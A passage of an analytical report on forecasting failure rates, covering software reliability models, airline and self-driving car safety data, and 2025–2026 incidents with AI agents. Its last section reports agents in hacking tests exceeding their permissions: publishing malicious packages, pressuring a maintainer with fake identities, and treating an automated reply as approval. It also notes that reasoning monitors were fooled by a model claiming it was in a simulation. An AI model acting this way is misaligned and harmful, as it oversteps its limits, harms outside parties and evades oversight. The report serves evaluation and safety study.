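
- Goel–Okumoto: *N*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e⁻ᵇᵗ)
- Musa–Okumoto: *N*(*t*) = *c* ln(1 + *dt*)

The Goel–Okumoto model assumes a fixed number of faults, each equally likely to surface, so the failure rate drops exponentially towards zero. In the Musa–Okumoto model, later fixes reduce the failure rate less than early ones, and failures never stop completely.

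An exercise in the online tutorial *Reliability Growth Analysis* supplies a small record to try them on. A system has failed three times by 200 hours of testing, five times by 450, seven by 750, eight by 1,100, nine by 1,500 and ten by 2,000. For the power law to pass through the counts at 450 and 2,000 hours, β must be ln(10/5) / ln(2,000/450), or about 0.465. It then predicts 10 × 2⁰·⁴⁶⁵ = 13.8 failures by 4,000 hours, which is 3.8 more. The other two curves can pass through the same two points:

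| Curve | Failures in the next 2,000 hours | Failures in the next 18,000 hours | Total testing to reach one failure per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 3.8 | 19 | about 710,000 hours |
| Musa–Okumoto | 2.6 | 9 | about 40,000 hours |
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.6 | 0.6 | about 3,500 hours |

Each curve is within one failure of every count in the record, but the amounts of testing they imply differ by a factor of 200. Success curves for agents have the same problem, since they agree near the 50% horizon and diverge at 99%.

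### What the models assume

All these models assume that engineers fix each fault soon after it appears, that the fixes add few new faults, and that the system faces the same conditions throughout. Mičko and colleagues explain how ordinary software development breaks these assumptions. Fixes wait in a queue, and programmers test them less thoroughly than the original code, so new faults are more likely to go unnoticed. Programmers also keep adding features during testing.

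Changing conditions can reverse the apparent trend. The Council gives the example of a system that engineers test in the cold, repair, and then test in the heat. After the repairs it has fewer faults, but it may fail more often in the heat. A gentle laboratory test followed by a rough field test has the same effect. *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a guide from the software company ReliaSoft, says the model is for tracking reliability within one phase of testing, not across phases.

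The task mix can also shift after release. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found changes in the kinds of event that turned its faults into failures.

Another model used for US defence systems treats each cause of failure separately and allows for imperfect fixes. Suppose engineers intend to fix the causes of 70% of a system's failures, and each fix removes 80% of the failures from its cause. The failure rate then can't fall below 44% of its original level (30% + 70% × 20%), however long testing continues, whereas under a power law it would keep falling toward zero. The estimates of how well fixes work come from experts or past projects, and the Council warns that they are subjective and uncertain.

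### How well the models predicted

Mičko and colleagues fitted their nine models to almost 400,000 reported defects from 88 open-source projects. Each model fitted well, with an average *R*² between 0.90 and 0.98, but a running total of defects can only rise, so almost any smooth rising curve will match it fairly well. Mičko and colleagues did not test predictions, and they caution that a model can fit well and predict badly. In an earlier comparison they cite, of three models on five projects, the best-fitting model gave the worst predictions.

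*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) concludes that nobody can tell in advance which model, if any, will be accurate for a given system. Models with similar assumptions often give different results for the same data, and sometimes they all make the same wrong prediction. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right. The survey suggests using the models to estimate a system's current reliability instead of forecasting its future reliability.

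The Council reached a similar view. It accepts using the models to plan tests and track progress if someone checks the assumptions, but it does not support using them to forecast reliability without thorough validation. It expects that validation would regularly show the models failing to predict "past the very near future".

According to the National Research Council, half of the 52 major defence systems that the Pentagon's testing office reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability requirements, but all 52 went into full production. In many projects, the first test alone produced far more failures than planners had expected. Many of the systems started from weak designs, so these misses don't measure the error of any one model.

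### Faults that almost never appear

Edward Adams of IBM found one reason why software failure rates are hard to extrapolate. In 1984 he published an analysis of how often individual faults in IBM's large software products caused problems for customers. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of running on a single machine. Most of the benefit of fixing faults came from a small number of frequent ones, which customers ran into early. Adams thought that once a product had some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer should fix most remaining faults only after running into them, because installing a fix takes work and the fix may contain a fault of its own.

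Suppose that a program has 20 faults that each cause a failure once in five years and 330 that each do so once in 5,000 years. The 20 frequent faults cause four failures a year, while the 330 rare ones together cause one every 15 years. Fixing all 330 rare faults would cut the failure rate by less than 2%, whereas fixing a single frequent one would cut it by 5%. The number of faults fixed is therefore a poor measure of how much more reliable a program has become.

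The spread of rates also determines how the failure rate falls. Suppose that faults are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the number with a rate between λ and λ + dλ is *n* dλ/λ. A fault with rate λ has a chance e⁻λᵗ of remaining undiscovered after *t* hours. If engineers fix every fault they discover, the remaining failure rate is

∫ λ × e⁻λᵗ × (*n*/λ) dλ = *n*/*t*, with λ running from 0 to infinity

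Halving the failure rate therefore takes twice as much total running time, and each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much. The Musa–Okumoto curve has this shape once *t* is large. The Goel–Okumoto curve is much more optimistic because it assumes every fault causes failures at the same rate, so testing soon removes nearly all of them.

Rare faults matter more when many copies of a program run at once. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about twice a year on 10,000 machines running continuously. The 330 rare faults in the example would then cause about 660 failures a year, and a company that cares mainly about severe failures could not ignore them. The developer of a popular agent may face the same problem.

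### The decline in airline accidents

Airlines have a much better record than these models would predict. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) sorts passenger and cargo jets into four generations by cockpit technology. The rates below are ten-year averages. The rates for the first two generations are from about 1981 and 2008, when those aircraft were leaving service, and the other two are from 2025.

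| Generation | First year | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and simple autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Flight envelope protection is software that stops those commands from taking the aircraft outside safe limits. For example, it prevents the pilot from raising the nose too far.

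Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) also finds a steep decline, with a fatal accident rate 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, while departures rose by 22%. Boeing counts only 31 fatal accidents worldwide in 2016–2025, too few to infer a trend from a single year. Airbus's *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) reports no fatal accidents in 2023 and four in 2024. If the true average is three a year, about one year in 20 would have none by chance.

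Deaths can also rise while the accident rate falls. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, accidents of all kinds fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights in 2025, but deaths rose from 244 to 394, mostly because of two crashes (newmobility.news, *IATA Safety Report 2025*, 2026).

Even in aviation, the failure rate depends on what people count. For 2025, Airbus reports three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights, or 0.09 per million, while IATA, which includes more kinds of aircraft, reports eight in 38.7 million, or 0.21 per million. The figures from Airbus and Boeing also leave out the year's deadliest crash, Air India Flight 171, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause.

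### How much automation explains

The best evidence that automation improves safety is that specific kinds of accident became rarer in aircraft with technology to prevent them. Airbus reports that fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent in third-generation aircraft, which introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings, than in second-generation aircraft. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits flight envelope protection with a 91% drop in fatal loss-of-control accidents from the third generation to the fourth.

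But Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The generations also flew in different decades, with different training and regulation. Comparing only recent years removes some of these differences, and the third generation's fatal accident rate is still more than three times the fourth's.

Boeing's figures for individual models complicate the picture. They count fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft, over each model's whole life:

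| Model | Airbus' generation | Fatal accidents with aircraft destroyed | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100/-200 | 2 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | 3 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 3 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Original A320 family | 4 | 14 | 0.07 |

The 737-600 to -900 has less than a third of the accident rate of earlier 737s, although Airbus puts both in the same generation. Its rate also nearly matches that of the original A320 family, which has flight envelope protection. Something other than the generation of automation must account for much of the improvement. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture, including the crew teamwork methods that became standard in the 1980s.

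These figures cannot show how much each cause contributed. Automation probably prevented many accidents, but it did so with two trained pilots on board. The accident rate therefore can't show how safe the automation would be alone, just as a log of supervised agent work can't show how safe the agent would be without supervision.

### The 737 MAX

Each redesign of the 737 cut the rate by about 70%, from 0.87 to 0.27 to 0.08 such accidents per million departures. If that trend had continued, the next version, the 737 MAX, would have had a rate of about 0.025. The MAX made roughly 7.4 million departures up to the end of 2025, so the expected number of accidents at that rate would have been about 0.2, with about a 1.5% chance of two or more.

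The Boeing 737 MAX had two fatal crashes within two years of entering service, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing had added software called MCAS to compensate by pushing the nose down automatically. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not regain control. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft until Boeing changed the system.

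Two accidents are too few to measure the rate precisely, but nobody could have predicted them from the trend in earlier rates, which came from aircraft without MCAS. The fleet-wide rate would not have revealed the danger either, because a new model makes few flights at first. If a model makes 1% of all flights and is ten times as dangerous as the others, the overall rate rises by only 9%, far less than it varies from year to year by chance.

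The MAX also shows why "more automation" is too broad a description to forecast from. MCAS and flight envelope protection are both software that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. Airbus associates flight envelope protection with a large fall in fatal accidents, while MCAS contributed directly to two crashes.

### What kept the aviation trend steady

An airline flight has consisted of the same phases since the 1960s, so accidents per flight measure roughly the same thing in every decade. The technology requires every airliner to take off, cruise and land, and institutions keep flights similar through air traffic rules, airport standards and licences.

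Aircraft accident reporting is also unusually complete. Airliner crashes are hard to hide, but counting flights and collecting reports of less serious events depends on laws and international bodies. Even the crash data has gaps. Airbus leaves most jets built outside the West out of its statistics because it lacks information about them.

The growth models assume that engineers fix each fault they find, and in aviation, institutions do most of this work. Flight recorders preserve evidence, but investigators have to establish the cause, and regulators can require every airline to make the same repair. This process can stall, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports IATA's concern that delayed investigations are holding back safety improvements.

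Aircraft change slowly, too. Third-generation jets still made 41% of flights in 2025, 45 years after the first one entered service. Change is slow because airliners are expensive and last for decades, and because regulators must approve each new design before it carries passengers. Statisticians can therefore collect years of evidence on a design while it is still in use, which they cannot do for agents because agents are updated monthly.

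Regulators certify each aircraft for stated weights, speeds and conditions, and pilots train to stay within them. Envelope protection builds some of these limits into the aircraft, but an institution has to set them and check that airlines comply. Certification can fail, as it did when regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators then used a second safeguard, their power to ground every MAX at once, and the aircraft had no more fatal crashes through 2025.

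Governments could create similar institutions for agents without changing the technology. They could require companies to report failures, pay for independent investigations and suspend a model that proves dangerous. Keeping the task stable and change slow would be much harder, because companies buy agents to do varied work and developers compete by releasing better models every few months.

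## Failure trends in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for AI agents. They depend on trained models, developers update them often, and companies have removed the human supervisors from some of them on public roads. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without human drivers to test a forecast. Their rate of injury crashes has held fairly steady, but the figures that companies reported from supervised driving would have been a poor basis for predicting that rate.

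Driver-assistance software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. A driverless car doesn't need that person. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the most automated cars in use today, known as Level 4, do all the driving themselves, but only under specified conditions, such as certain places or weather. A Level 4 car may still carry a safety driver during testing, and removing that driver is like letting an agent act without approval.

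### Disengagements

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes these as cases where a human driver had to take over because of a technology failure or a safety concern (*Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). In 2020, Claims Journal called the reports a "selective snapshot", but also the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public.

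Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) gives Waymo's early figures, The Robot Report gives Cruise's for 2020, and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog gives Waymo's for 2025. The others come from two sites that copy articles from The Verge, thevergetoday.pages.dev and techyes.pages.dev. (Cruise was General Motors' self-driving company.)

| Year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
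|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | – |
| 2018 | 11,000 | – |
| 2019 | – | 12,221 |
| 2020 | about 30,000 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | – |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – |

Waymo's miles per disengagement grew more than fivefold from 2017 to 2020. At that pace, the figure would have reached about 500,000 miles by 2025, 26 times the actual number. The trend ended in 2021, when disengagements rose from 21 to 292. Waymo attributed the increase to introducing a new vehicle.

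Disengagement rates were also a poor way to compare companies. Waymo and Cruise reported nearly the same rate in 2020, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars later crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. In 2025, Amazon's Zoox reported 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times Waymo's figure. Nobody outside Zoox can check whether its driverless cars are also safer, because Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate.

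Companies' figures are hard to compare, partly because they count interventions differently, as Robohub points out. They also choose where to test, and a car on quiet suburban streets needs fewer interventions than one in a city centre. A company could improve its number by telling its safety drivers to intervene less, which would make the tests more dangerous. Some companies disliked the publicity. According to another article copied by techyes.pages.dev, the reporting requirement was probably one reason Uber refused to get a permit.

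Even an honest count of disengagements includes times when the driver took over only out of caution, and it omits mistakes the driver didn't notice. The reports also cover only testing. In California in 2025, Waymo's test cars drove 3.3 million miles, while its driverless service drove tens of millions. The California DMV now lists other data for companies to report, including hard braking, crashes, police notices of traffic violations, and mileage from both testing and commercial service.

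*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) estimates the failures that safety drivers prevented. When a safety driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and counted the simulated collisions along with the real ones. But according to the paper, its 6.1 million supervised miles were enough to detect only moderate-to-large differences in the rates of minor collisions.

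### Waymo's crash rate

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars. Waymo compares its reports with police records of human drivers' crashes. A peer-reviewed study led by Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano (2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, the study found that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

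Waymo's latest figures extend to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. They count any crash that injured someone, no matter who was at fault:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
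| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95%. That figure is based on only three crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers, so its interval is wider, from 85% to 99%.

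The choice of benchmark adds uncertainty that these intervals leave out. Waymo uses human drivers' crashes on the same types of road and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

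Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Nationally, the police record 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing its crashed vehicles with human crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's advantage over the average car mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Teoh and colleagues think the average driver is a legitimate baseline, but add that beating it doesn't make a driverless car "safe".

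### An independent check

Waymo produced most of this evidence, but Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 22% of them to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure. But nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury.

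The study's judgements are independent, but its mileage and crash descriptions came from Waymo. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the results show the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Reading every report by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore include every company, but it can't calculate their crash rates.

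### Whether the rate stayed stable

In 2023, peer-reviewed research found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. The reduction is now 82% over 271.3 million miles. Each of Waymo's updates includes all the earlier miles, so old results could hide a recent change. Subtracting Waymo's March 2026 totals from its June totals leaves 51 million new miles with about 27 injury crashes, compared with about 161 for human drivers over the same distance. This is a reduction of about 83% on the new miles alone.

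Waymo counted three serious crashes in both updates, although human drivers would have had about eight more. It leaves out a case if it can't get the police report in time, so the latest count may still rise.

Collisions per trip can follow a different trend from injury crashes per mile. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a tally of data from California's utilities commission, shows 7.1 Waymo collisions per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 6.2 in the previous quarter. This rate includes collisions that injured no one, and it would change with trip length even if the rate per mile stayed the same.

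Waymo's crash rate also changed fairly little from city to city. Its highest rate in the table is 1.7 times its lowest, whereas the human rates differ by a factor of 3.4. A forecaster would therefore have predicted the crash rate in a new city better by assuming Waymo's rate would stay the same than by assuming the same percentage reduction from the human rate. The evidence from Atlanta is thin, though, with only about seven injury crashes.

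Early results from a new city can make self-driving cars look safer or more dangerous than they are. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed 3% more often than human drivers in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes in about half a million miles. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The comparisons cover different kinds of crash, but two crashes would be too few to justify either a warning or reassurance.

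Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so the forecast can't yet be extended to freeways. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data included no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company found this weakness before it appeared in the city's crash figures.

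Waymo's injury crash rate may not keep falling as its software improves. Rear-end collisions make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those in the human benchmark. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. Even if Waymo eliminated every other type of injury crash, its rate would drop by only about half.

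### Fatal crashes

Waymo has not driven enough miles for firm conclusions about deaths. It has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths in those miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed him.

Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have about six over the distance it has driven, with a 1.7% chance of at most one and a 6% chance of at most two. So one additional fatal crash could determine whether the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The counts include fatal crashes of any cause, so even a significant difference would not show how often the software causes a death.

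### Cruise and the stopped school buses

A self-driving system can have a good average safety record and still have a serious flaw. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service that month.

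In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise said the software could mistake this kind of collision for a side impact and pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 5 million miles would have a 5% to 39% chance of having at least one. Ordinary crash counts could not have reliably revealed the flaw, because it only mattered after an unusual first collision.

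There had been other reasons to worry about Cruise. Teoh and colleagues found 41 possibly reportable crashes of its driverless cars, 38 of them in 2023. They considered Cruise's cars the likely cause, or a possible one, in 22% of these crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. But they did not have Cruise's mileage, so they could not compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

A different Waymo failure didn't appear in its crash rate. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because their software could let them drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district had reported 19 such cases that school year, including some after Waymo updated the software. None injured anyone, so Waymo's injury statistics for Austin looked good throughout.

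Because all the cars ran the same software, Waymo could correct their behavior around school buses across the whole fleet at once, but the first attempt didn't fully work. A forecast of injury crashes might have remained accurate even while children near school buses were at greater risk. In a separate case, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

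### Tesla's move to robotaxis

Tesla sells driver assistance to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reports that Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. The robotaxis differed from owners' cars in who supervised them, where they drove and what they did.

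Tesla advertises nine times fewer major collisions with its supervised system than with human drivers, but its early robotaxi figures looked much worse. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* (Dagens) relays an estimate of 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. That is one every 57,000 miles, about four times as often as Tesla says the average American has a minor crash.

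The factor of four is probably too high, because companies have to report incidents that human drivers often wouldn't. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were worth reporting to the police, as in Teoh and colleagues' sample, its rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, almost the same as the human rate. But NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents just before Tesla's launch, so the true share is probably higher than 22%. The observers may also have prevented some crashes. Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the reports, because Tesla redacts its descriptions of what happened.

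Tesla has since removed the observers from some cars. Compton (2026) reports the company's claim for July 2026 in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, 380,000 miles would produce about 1.5 police-reported crashes, with a one in five chance of none. The record is encouraging, but it covers too few miles to show much about how these cars compare with human drivers. Federal crash reports also have no "notable" category.

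More recent figures may be worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a self-published analysis by a critic of Tesla, finds that crashes of both the company's supervised system and its robotaxis have increased faster than the miles driven. City driving, which Motorhead considers much harder than highway driving, rose from 36% to 42% of the supervised system's miles in about a year. This shift could explain part of the increase in crashes per mile, even if the software didn't get worse on any given road.

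### Which forecasts would have worked

Someone who assumed in 2023 that Waymo would keep an 80% advantage over human drivers would have expected about 205 injury crashes by June 2026. The actual number was about 183. The estimate was close partly by luck, because Waymo had counted only three injury crashes when it first announced its results at 7.1 million miles, according to another Verge article copied by techyes.pages.dev (2023). Three crashes were consistent with a total anywhere from about 30 to 450 after 38 times as many miles.

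The successful forecast also assumed a constant advantage, whereas a forecast of further nines of reliability would assume that failures keep falling exponentially. The successful one applied to one company's driverless cars on city streets, and to a kind of crash common enough to count. Waymo helped keep those conditions stable by choosing where its cars could drive and entering new areas gradually, much as regulators and airlines keep flights within tested limits.

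The same method would have failed for disengagements, where one new vehicle reversed years of apparent progress. Tesla's supervised record was also a poor guide to how its robotaxis would perform, because that record included the owners' interventions. The Cruise and school bus failures had no earlier trend to extend, because nobody had been counting such events.

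## Failures of deployed AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive and how many crashes they have, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Developers of AI agents publish much less about how their products are used. The public record of agent failures consists of news reports, surveys, developers' disclosures and tests. Few of its figures include a denominator, such as the number of tasks attempted, and most that do are from tests designed to be difficult.

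| Evidence | What it counts | Out of what | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Events that someone reported | Unknown | Counts follow news coverage |
| Company surveys | Companies that recall a failure | Companies that answered | Volunteers answer, and heavy users have more chances to fail |
| Developers' disclosures | Failures that a search found | Records searched | The result depends on where the developer looked |
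| Institutes' tests | Runs with forbidden behavior | All runs | Testers choose conditions likely to provoke it |

### Incident databases and surveys

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, and their editors decide what counts as one incident. In July 2026, agents in a British government test took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* lists them as a single incident. The OECD runs a monitor that also logs hazards. Its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is about a product launch, and OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) followed four days later, about the same model.

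Even with consistent entries, the number recorded would be the product of how much people use agents, how often the agents fail, and what share of failures people report. If a database's entries tripled in a year, the failure rate would have fallen by 85% if use grew tenfold and the reported share doubled, but risen by half if use only doubled and the reported share stayed the same.

Surveys report the share of companies that had failures, not the share of tasks that failed. In the VentureBeat survey, for example, 61% of the companies that test AI features said that customers had seen a failure in the past year. If such failures were independent and equally common at every company, each company would average −ln(1 − 0.61), or 0.94, failures a year. That is about one failure per 10,000 tasks for a company that runs 10,000 tasks a year, but about one per 10 million for a company that runs 10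 million.

Vendors run some of these surveys. Sinch, which surveyed companies about agents in customer service, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells communications services to businesses.

### What developers find in their own logs

Developers can search their own records, which gives them a total to compare failures against, although that total is not always useful. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to outsiders' systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

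Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no other case as serious.

The three original incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 transcripts in the first search. Adding the fourth incident brings the total to seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts in the last search. The second rate is about 2,900 times lower, even though it includes one more run. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model was told to attack something and was connected to the internet by mistake.

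The number of failures counted also depends on whether the search recognises them as failures. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Monitors with this weakness would undercount failures where the written reasoning includes a plausible excuse.

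Some runs also end better than most reruns would. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Forecasters need to know how likely each outcome is, and they can't estimate that from a single transcript.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the test that led to the 19 actions in its *Incident Report*. Seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge on simulated networks, and in ten of those attempts agents acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of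 real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Mythos 5's true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The absence of this behavior in the other models is also weak evidence, since they averaged only about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still act this way up to 28% of the time.

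These figures come from tests in which AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so they are not rates for ordinary use. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behavior is outside these tests.

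AISI then built a simulation based on such incidents. The model is given a difficult hacking test that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the responses of every outside system, so the agent can't harm anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results from September 2026. With its filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

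Small changes to the instructions greatly affect these rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published before AISI's own results, gives a lower rate for the same kind of test. The rate was 12% (60 of 499 runs) when the instructions didn't mention the internet and 0.4% (2 of 500) when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

Nobody was supervising the simulated agents. Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. In ordinary use, a person might have refused permission.

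To turn 29.2% into a rate for ordinary use, a forecaster would need to know how often real tasks resemble the test and how often safeguards would stop the attack. If one task in 10,000 resembled the test and safeguards stopped 90% of attacks, about one task in 340,000 would end in an attack. If only one task in a million resembled the test, the rate would fall to about one in 34 million. The share of attacks that safeguards would stop is also uncertain. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, but three out of three is consistent with a true rate as low as 37%.

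### Why a more capable model can have the higher rate

To complete an attack, an agent has to attempt it and then succeed. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs. If one succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and the other in almost all of them, they complete attacks in 6% and about 29% of runs. A difference in skill alone could therefore produce a gap like the one between Sol and Astra.

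GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra are much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks. In a December test covered by Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both Astra models took over a well-protected simulated company network, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The simulated company had no security team, so a defended company would be a harder target, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

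Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models. Persistence may also contribute. Astra's median successful run in the December test took 42.6 hours. If an agent has a constant 1% chance each hour of turning to a forbidden method, the chance that it does so is 5% in a five-hour run and 33% in a 40-hour run.

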